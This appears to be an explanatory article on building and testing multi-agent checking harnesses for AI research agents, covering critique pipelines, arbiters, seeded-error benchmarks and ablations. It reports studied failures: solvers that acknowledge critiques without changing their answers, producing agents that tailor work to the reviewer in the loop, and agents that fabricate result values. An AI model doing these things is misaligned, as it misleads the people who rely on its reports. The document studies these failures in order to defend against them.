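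Yang and colleagues then changed how the pipeline delivered its critiques. When they required the solver to acknowledge each critique, the share of useful critiques that changed the answer fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The solver could meet the requirement with a polite reply and keep its answer. When they placed the critique directly in the solver's working context, the share of problems solved rose to 86.3%. It is unclear why, because only 22.7% of useful critiques then changed the next answer, still fewer than in the original pipeline.

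For someone building such a system, the failed requirement is the more useful result. If the producing agent only has to write "addressed" in a field, it will write that whether or not it has fixed the problem. The harness should check whether the relevant file changed, and keep the issue open if it did not and the agent has given no evidence against the objection.

### Veto or advice

The table also shows a drawback of making objections binding. The solver in the pipeline could ignore its reviewer, and it rejected many useful critiques but also kept most of its correct answers when the reviewer wrongly objected. A veto works well when an objection is nearly always right or when someone can test it. Since objections vary in how reliable and testable they are, the harness can make some more binding than others.

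| Objection | Force | How to settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A script finds a breach of the locked plan | Veto | The agent corrects the work, or a person amends the plan |
| A checking agent supplies a failing test or a contradictory file | Veto until answered | The harness reruns the test |
| A checking agent argues that the design is flawed but has no test | The producing agent must answer with evidence | A third agent rules, using the plan and the record |
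| A checking agent finds the work weak or uninteresting | Advice | A person decides, if the matter is important |

The last row covers overall scores and recommendations to accept or reject. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* warns against using such verdicts as an autonomous gate. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This is compatible with the warning, because a review can contain excellent comments and still end in an unreliable verdict. A builder can treat each comment as a separate issue and disregard the score.

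### Who settles a disagreement

When checking agents disagree with one another, or with the producing agent, many systems let a senior agent decide, such as JFC's arbiter. The senior agent is supposed to judge the arguments on their merits, but it may simply favor the side with more of them.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on eight models with 118 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper came with three vague reviews opposing the conference's actual decision and one specific review supporting it. The models could also read the whole paper. On average, they sided with the vague majority 48% of the time, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

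Some of these decisions may reflect honest disagreement with the conference. To allow for this, Xie and colleagues also had the models decide from the paper alone. The vague majority still had an average effect of 17 percentage points, though it had no effect on Opus 5. Removing the numerical scores from the reviews made almost no difference.

Instructing the senior agents to decide independently and not to tally votes helped in part. They then followed the vague majority in only 28% of cases, but the rate at which they followed a majority whose reviews were specific and agreed with the conference also fell, from 99% to 91%. A second senior agent added almost nothing. Without the extra instructions, it confirmed the first one's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases.

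The same models did far better when they could look up the answer. In another test, they judged court cases in which one side's argument contained a false statement that the case record contradicted, and only 2.9% of their rulings repeated it. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues found, since their main agent caught invented results but misjudged its reviewers. The harness should therefore ask both sides what file or test would settle the question before asking an arbiter to rule.

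The arbiter should also read the original objections, because a summary of several reviews could omit the conditions attached to them. In a third test, the models wrote reports that summarized evidence from witnesses, each of whom had attached two limitations to a claim. Depending on the model, the reports left out both limitations for between 20% and 65% of the claims they cited.

### Checkers that read one another's verdicts

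Checking agents may also come to agree too easily. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a December 2026 study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to those of human reviewers. Such conformity makes agreement between checkers weaker evidence than it appears.

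Wei and colleagues also had nine models adjudicate each paper after reading its reviews. For one paper that the conference had rejected, all nine recommended acceptance when they read AI reviews, but most rejected it when they read the original human reviews. Across the experiment, all nine contradicted the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews.

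The gap is hard to interpret. The conferences had the human reviews when they made their decisions, so adjudicators who read the same reviews would naturally agree with those decisions more often. The conferences can also be wrong about a paper. The numbers do show that nine adjudicators can be unanimous because they have all read the same material.

The two-pass review described earlier can limit this. Each checking agent submits its objections before it sees anyone else's, and has to cite a file if it changes its verdict afterwards. The harness also keeps the first version of each review, since agents readily imitate one another, as Gao and Xiao's agents did.

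### Revising against one reviewer

A harness could also skip the individual issues and have an agent revise until a reviewer's score is high enough. The score can then rise for two reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

First, a paper can pass by chance. Suppose a paper deserves a 6, the threshold is 8, and the reviewer's scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of one point. The reviewer will give it an 8 or higher on only about 2% of readings. Over ten rounds, however, about one in five such papers will reach the threshold without any improvement, and the process will stop there. Accepting that score is the same error as reporting the best of ten training runs.

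The second reason is that the producing agent adapts to the reviewer. Each critique shows what the reviewer looks for, and the agent can supply that even if it doesn't make the experiment sounder. If the reviewer favors long tables of results and overlooks leaked test data, the agent will lengthen its tables and may leave the leak unfixed.

A second reviewer that plays no part in the revisions can reveal both effects. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison for a system developed mainly at Google. A reviewing agent called ScholarPeer scores each draft from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, other agents plan and run more experiments and revise the paper, until the score reaches 8 or the rounds run out. The researchers also had the Stanford Agentic Reviewer score the papers. The table covers 49 research problems.

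| Rounds of revision | Score from the reviewer in the loop | Papers it accepted | Score from the held-out reviewer | Papers it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 23 | 5.6 | 24 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 39 | 5.8 | 36 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 46 | 5.7 | 34 |

The first round seems to have helped. The held-out reviewer accepted 12 more papers. Its average score rose by only 0.2, but its scores vary little between papers, so this is a larger change than it looks. The agents had run new experiments, which may have improved the papers. In the second round, ScholarPeer, the reviewer in the loop, accepted another seven papers, while the held-out reviewer accepted two fewer. This is expected if the agents were by then mainly satisfying ScholarPeer, though a difference of two papers could also be chance.

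Nam and colleagues conclude that their review process generalizes to other reviewers, though the second round doesn't support this as the first did. The held-out reviewer is also a weak test. It recommended accepting early drafts of the two papers that experts rejected in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and two AI reviewers may share preferences. Nine human reviewers rated 33 of ScientistTwo's papers about level with human-written ones overall, but they judged the finished papers, so their ratings can't show what the revisions contributed.

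When the method described in a paper does not match the code, either one can be corrected. An audit of ScientistTwo without its last repair step found such mismatches in 11 of 49 cases. The system resolved them by rewriting the method section, after which all 49 passed. The papers then accurately described what the agents had run. But if the plan specified a different method, the right correction is to change the code and rerun the experiment, and only the locked plan can show whether the paper or the code is wrong.

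The safest rule is to stop when every blocking issue is closed, whatever the score. If a builder also wants a score, a reviewer that took no part in the revisions should give it once, at the end.

### When to stop and when to call a person

Most of the benefit of revision comes early. In five of the eight debate tests that Nilayam and colleagues ran, accuracy changed by at most two points across all rounds. When GPT-4.1 gained 8.5 points, 6.7 came in the first round. These results and ScientistTwo's second round make two rounds per issue a reasonable default, with a third only if the second produced new evidence.

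A person should take over in four situations:

- The same blocking issue is still open after the last permitted round.
- The correction would change the hypothesis, the primary comparison or anything else in the locked plan.
- Two agents disagree and no affordable test would settle the matter.
- Several objections point to the same flaw in the approach, so that further revision would only add caveats.

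Both agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues got stuck in the last situation. A harness can roughly detect it by counting the issues that the producing agent has answered by weakening a claim instead of changing the experiment. If that number keeps growing, the person has to choose between trying a new approach and ending the project.

The agents also need permission to end without a positive result. Kirgis and colleagues required their agents to write a paper and gave them no way to abstain, which they suspect is partly why one agent argued from its failed attempts that no solution existed. If nobody is available to decide, the harness should stop without a result, as QuantHarness does, and keep the open issues with the evidence.

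## Testing whether the checks catch what one agent misses

Every check takes computing time and sends some correct work back, so it is worthwhile only if it catches errors that a single agent with the same resources would miss. To find out whether it does, a builder needs a controlled comparison with known errors and a fair baseline. A list of errors caught by a team of agents is not enough, because the single agent might have caught them too.

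### Seeded errors and clean work

To test the checks, the builder copies finished experiments they have good reason to trust and seeds errors into the plans, code, results and claims of most copies. The best errors to seed are modeled on agents' own failures, such as a setting hardcoded to its default value, a number from the wrong run or a baseline with too few training steps. The builder leaves the other copies clean to measure false alarms, because a checker that objects to everything would find every seeded error.

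*Auditing AI peer reviewers* used 45 copies with errors and 15 clean ones in each of its two fields. Three models from different companies judged whether a review had identified each seeded error, and all three agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 verdicts. When they split or were unsure, one of them decided again after being given the whole paper. For the clean copies, another agent counted only clear false alarms and ignored points open to interpretation, so the true number of unhelpful objections is probably higher.

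The work assumed to be free of errors needs checking too, because it can contain accidental defects, as Dong's supposedly correct programs did. People also make mistakes when they prepare an answer key. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and a human agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found that both had made errors.

The choice of seeded errors determines which weaknesses the test can reveal. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. Seven errors were missed by every system, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A test that only altered numbers would not have revealed this weakness. Agents also leave out control groups and discarded runs, so a test for experiments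 should include such omissions.

### A fair baseline

The single agent needs the same model, tools, files and total budget as the team. If the checking agents add 50% to the cost of an experiment, the single agent should get 50% more to spend on checking or repeating its own work.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) enforces a limit on the total tokens that all agents generate in each run, including hidden reasoning, commands to tools and messages to other agents. It separately reports how much text the agents read. Reading can cost more than generating text in a layer of checks, since a checking agent may read a long execution record and write only three lines. A builder should therefore also compare total cost in money.

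The single agent should also be free to use its budget for several independent attempts, which is the simplest approach. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that compared reasoning methods on equal budgets. That work found that asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer could beat more elaborate methods, and that debate between agents sometimes did worse.

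To find out what each check contributes, the builder also removes one check at a time and gives the saved budget to the remaining agents. Each version of the team works on the same copies several times. For every version, the builder records the errors caught, the correct work rejected, the repairs, the damage and the cost.

### An example with 100 seeded errors

Suppose the single agent finds 60 of 100 seeded errors and a checking agent finds 70. Both find the same 55.

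| | Checking agent finds it | Checking agent misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent finds it | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Single agent misses it | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The single agent finds 60 errors and the checking agent finds 70, including 15 that the single agent missed, so together they find 75. This combined figure can't be worked out from the two totals alone. If the checking agent had found all 60 of the single agent's errors and ten more, the two would have found 70 together. If it had found only 30 of them and 40 others, they would have found 100.

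An exact McNemar test shows whether the difference between the agents could be due to chance. It leaves out the 80 errors that both found or both missed, because these cannot favor either agent. If the agents were equally good, each of the other 20 errors would be equally likely to have been found by either one, like a coin toss. The chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is 21,700 / 1,048,576, or 2.1%. Doubling this to include results equally lopsided in the other direction gives p = 0.04. An unpaired test, which treats 60% and 70% as scores on two separate sets of errors, gives a p-value of about 0.14.

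This compares one pass by each agent, but a builder has to decide how to use the extra budget. Suppose the single agent uses the checking agent's share for a second pass and finds 8 of the 40 errors it had missed, including 3 of the 15 the checking agent found. The team still finds more errors, 75 to 68. But the checking agent found 12 errors that the second pass missed, and the second pass found 5 that the checking agent missed. This gives p = 0.14, so the team's advantage, which looked significant against one pass, is no longer clear against a single agent with the same budget.

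One hundred seeded errors is also a fairly small test. Suppose 20 of them are found by only one of the two agents, and the checking agent is truly three times as likely as the other to be the one that finds them. The result will then be significant only about 62% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 30 such errors, or 150 seeded errors in all.

Errors in the same paper may not be independent, so *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) resamples whole papers when it calculates confidence intervals.

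False alarms can outweigh the benefit of the extra errors a checking agent catches. Suppose the agent rejects 12 of 100 clean results, and one in ten results in the builder's real work is wrong. Among 1,000 results, the agent will catch about 15 additional errors and wrongly reject 108 correct results. If each rejection leads to a new training run, the additional errors caught may not justify the compute.

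Litvak's test, like this example, had 100 errors. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together found 93, so the others caught 22 that the best one missed. This is good evidence that different systems miss different errors, but weaker evidence for using a team, because Litvak did not measure false positives and pooling every system costs much more than running one. People have done far worse than 71% in some tests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which 203 human reviewers found about a third of ten major errors.

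### When one verifier finds almost everything

On one recent benchmark, the best single verifier left hardly any errors for a second agent to find. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested automated verifiers on economics papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and laws. Their project at the University of Zurich had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers, too many to review by hand.

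They first wrote a catalog of error types called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). In the main test, each paper contains a single known error, and a verifier's score is the share of these errors it detects. Their example of what a verifier should check is a paper that names its data source and regression method and reports an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A verifier can compare each of these statements with a true answer.

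About eighteen months before the September 2026 report, the first reasoning models caught around 30% of errors. By February 2026, the best models caught five in six. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%.

If the single agent in the worked example had found 99 of the 100 errors, a team could have added only one. At that rate, it would take about 600 seeded errors to show a significant advantage for even a perfect checking agent, because the McNemar test requires at least six errors that only one agent finds. A team may add almost nothing to a strong single verifier when the errors are isolated and of the kinds in the catalog.

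The result is less reassuring for ordinary research, partly because the 99% measures only recall. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether verifiers' findings were valid, but they did this for Codex 5.5 high, the leader at the time, so the 99% has no corresponding precision figure.

Recall also falls when a paper contains more than one error, and papers written by agents often do. Litvak's papers had ten errors each on average, which may partly explain why the best system tested on them found only 71% of the errors, though the fields, systems and types of error also differed. Before adding a second agent, a builder could try correcting the errors the first verifier found and running the same verifier again.

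The verifiers' confidence scores are also poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated verifier is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too unreliable for deciding which papers can go without human review. The harness therefore should not skip a check because an agent is confident.

A group of checkers can still save money. The lowest price for reaching 50% recall fell roughly 90-fold in a year, and groups built mostly from open-weight models were highly cost-effective.

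More elaborate reviewing may also help with only some types of error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* planted errors in papers and compared a single request to a model with OpenAIReview, a system that keeps a running summary as it works through a paper. OpenAIReview found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments. It found only slightly more of the small errors in formulas, 47.3% compared with 45.8%, perhaps because a model can spot these without knowing the rest of the paper. The comparison tests a way of organizing the reading, not a team of agents. A builder should report recall separately for each type of error, since an average would hide these differences.

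### Removing one mechanism at a time

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, provide one of the few ablations of checks in a system that goes from a research idea to a finished paper. They removed three mechanisms that bear on checking:

- In the debates, three agents with different roles criticize the hypotheses, and another three later criticize the results. A further agent combines their views each time.
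- The repair loop diagnoses a failed experiment, then fixes it or sends the system back to choose a new hypothesis.
- The verification gate is ordinary code that stores every value the experiments produce. It rejects a paper if a number in the abstract or results section has no match under the same experimental condition.

They also removed the system's memory of lessons from earlier runs. Each version wrote papers on the same ten machine-learning topics without human help. It had three attempts per topic, and only the best one counted. Papers received a quality score from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as acceptance.

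| Version | Topics completed | Average quality | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 5.62 | 3 of 10 |
| Without debate | 10 of 10 | 4.25 | 1 of 10 |
| Without repair | 6 of 10 | 4.83 | 1 of 6 |
| Without memory of earlier runs | 9 of 10 | 5.14 | 2 of 9 |
| Without verification | 10 of 10 | 5.48 | 5 of 10 |
| Without debate and repair | 4 of 10 | 3.47 | 0 of 4 |

The system had five papers accepted without the verification gate and three with it. Liu and colleagues inspected the five and found that three contained values no experiment had produced. Only two therefore had genuine numbers, compared with all three of those accepted with the gate. On this evidence, the gate mainly prevented the acceptance of papers that should have been rejected, although a difference of one or two papers in ten could easily be chance. Builders should not judge a check by its effect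 on a quality score, since the scoring here rewarded fabricated results.

Removing debate lowered average quality by 1.37 points (p = 0.003), the largest drop from removing any single mechanism. However, it also removed the computation the debating agents would have used. The ablation has no version in which a single agent uses the same amount of computation to reconsider its own hypotheses and results, so part of debate's benefit may come from the extra computation.

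Removing debate lowered the quality score by 1.37 points, and removing repair lowered it by 0.79. Removing both lowered it by 2.15, almost exactly the sum of the separate losses (2.16), so the quality scores do not support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the mechanisms strengthen one another. Only the number of completed topics fell by more than the sum of the separate losses, and the difference was two topics.

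Counting the best of three attempts treats all the versions alike, but it makes the whole system look more reliable than it is. In a separate test with single runs, the fully automatic system averaged 4.03 on the eight topics where it produced a valid paper.

The debate and repair results are final scores, so they do not show how many errors the debates caught. The verification result concerns a specific error, fabricated numbers, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many genuine numbers the gate rejected.

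One of the ten topics also shows a kind of error the gate cannot catch. The experiment compared eight ways of choosing a model when data are scarce, and all eight returned a bias of zero. The gate passed the paper because the zeros were real outputs. When a person told the system to check whether the methods gave different results, it produced a usable comparison. A script could run the same check on any experiment that compares several conditions.

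### Comparing whole teams with simpler systems

Scientific agent systems are usually tested on narrow cases from their own fields, and *ST-Bench* (2026) notes that this leaves no standardized measure of what coordination contributes. Existing broader comparisons measure final scores, not the errors that agents catch. A team can score higher because it divides the work well or uses more computation, even if its agents never correct one another.

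*Cross-domain benchmarks reveal when coordinated AI agents improve scientific inference* (Wang and Buehler, 2026) compares coordinated agents with simpler methods on four tasks. It scores three of them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Coordinated agents | "Single-agent" summary |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the spread of diseases carried by mosquitoes and ticks | 0.944 | 0.736 |
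| Telling real planets from false signals | 0.955 | 0.951 |
| Recognizing past scientific revolutions | 0.969 | 0.969 |

The fourth task, which turned molecules into musical harmonies, had no single-agent comparison. For the planets, 12 real cases and 12 controls make 144 possible pairs, so the gap of 0.004 equals about half of one pair.

The large gain on diseases is not evidence for using several agents, either. The "single-agent" summary is the fraction of evidence sources that show a signal. The coordinated score also uses how many years in advance each signal appeared. Agents helped collect the evidence, but fixed scripts calculated both scores. The comparison therefore shows that timing is informative, and a single agent could have used the same timing.

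In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison of actual agents, testing nine models on six benchmarks, alone and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work separately and a final step only joins their answers. Centralized teams have a coordinating agent, decentralized teams debate, and hybrid teams combine the two. The table gives each team's success rate relative to the single agent's, so +80.8% in finance means the rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

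| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all teams was −0.3%. Financial analysis suits a team because separate agents can study news, company filings and operations at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, and the teams wasted effort on invented subtasks, such as having one agent look up a recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could see. Experiments contain both kinds of work. Nine search indexes can run side by side, but the analysis has to wait for the results.

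Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This fits the CRED results, in that a strong agent leaves less room for improvement. But the newest models in the study date from 2025, so the exact threshold may have moved.

In their best-known figures, they report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold, decentralized teams 7.8-fold, hybrid teams 5.1-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. They credit the coordinating agent in centralized teams with catching errors before the answers are combined. These figures estimate the extra work caused by poor coordination, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, and don't count wrong answers. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Independent teams, for example, failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio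 of 1.18.

The amplification figures also did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.66). The study therefore gives some support for having an agent review work before combining it, but the researchers did not plant errors deliberately or count how many the coordinating agent caught.

The budgets were also unequal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* points out that a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while a centralized team took 27.7. The teams' extra computation makes the lack of an average gain more striking.

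The most favorable result for a team comes from *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026). In their system, Station, six agents running on three models choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. Du and Chung gave the agents the main research questions of three recent machine-learning papers but withheld the findings. They then divided each paper's findings into about ten parts and counted how many appeared in the agents' final report.

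Station recovered 62.7% on average. Codex Multiagent-v2 recovered 15.4%, and The AI Scientist v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on its model. All the systems had the same total time for running experiments, but they may have used different numbers of tokens.

This large difference cannot be credited to checking. Codex Multiagent-v2 is also a team, with a main agent that delegates to others, so the comparison is partly between two teams. Station combined three models, while each of the other systems relied mainly on one. Du and Chung measured rediscovery, which resembles recall without precision because false findings in a report do not lower the score.

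They did test two mechanisms that resemble supervision. One agent holds the others to their research proposals, and every 50 rounds each agent must reassess its direction. When both mechanisms were removed, recovery on one of the three tasks fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The other systems recovered at most 19.2% on that task, so most of Station's lead must come from something other than these two mechanisms.

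### Equal token budgets

In the mathematics test by Yang and colleagues, a single agent that could retry its answers solved 78.8% of the problems, the pipeline with a reviewer solved 85.2%, and the open discussion solved 89.2%. But both multi-agent systems used several times as many tokens, and the test does not show how well the single agent would have done with the same number.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that required combining several facts. The teams included a debate and a team with an agent assigned to be skeptical. The study fixed the number of thinking tokens each system could use. At every budget tested except 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning, the single agent either performed best or was statistically indistinguishable from the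 best system.

At 500 tokens, for example, the single agent averaged 39.0% across the models and question sets, the debate 38.0%, and the team with the skeptic 36.5%. On one question set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher in a debate (66.0%) than alone (60.0%). Tran and Kiela warn that Gemini's budget setting is unreliable and can inflate a team's apparent gains, because a single call tends to end its reasoning well before the limit, while a team makes several calls.

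They also give a theoretical reason to expect this result. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in view, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. If M is produced from C alone, it cannot contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can lose information but cannot add any, so an ideal single agent with all of C should do at least as well as one that sees only M.

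Real agents are not ideal, and Tran and Kiela acknowledge that a team may do better when a single agent makes poor use of a long or confusing context. A research agent's context can easily become long and confusing. The inequality also applies only to the information the agents start with. A checking agent that reruns a program or opens a raw log obtains evidence that was not in C, so its report can add information. A single agent could do the same, so a fair test must give it the same tools.

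Tran and Kiela measured correct answers to questions, so their results do not show whether a checking agent would catch more errors in an experiment. Other comparisons at equal budgets or workloads have the same limitation. For example, *CooperBench* (2026) found that cooperating coding agents performed much worse than one agent with the same total workload, but those agents divided the work rather than checking it.

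*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a more encouraging test, in which sixteen agents organized with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents with the same budget. The paper's own system has about ten thousand agents, including skeptics that compete for funds to replicate other agents' results. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared it with simpler arrangements given the same amount of computing.
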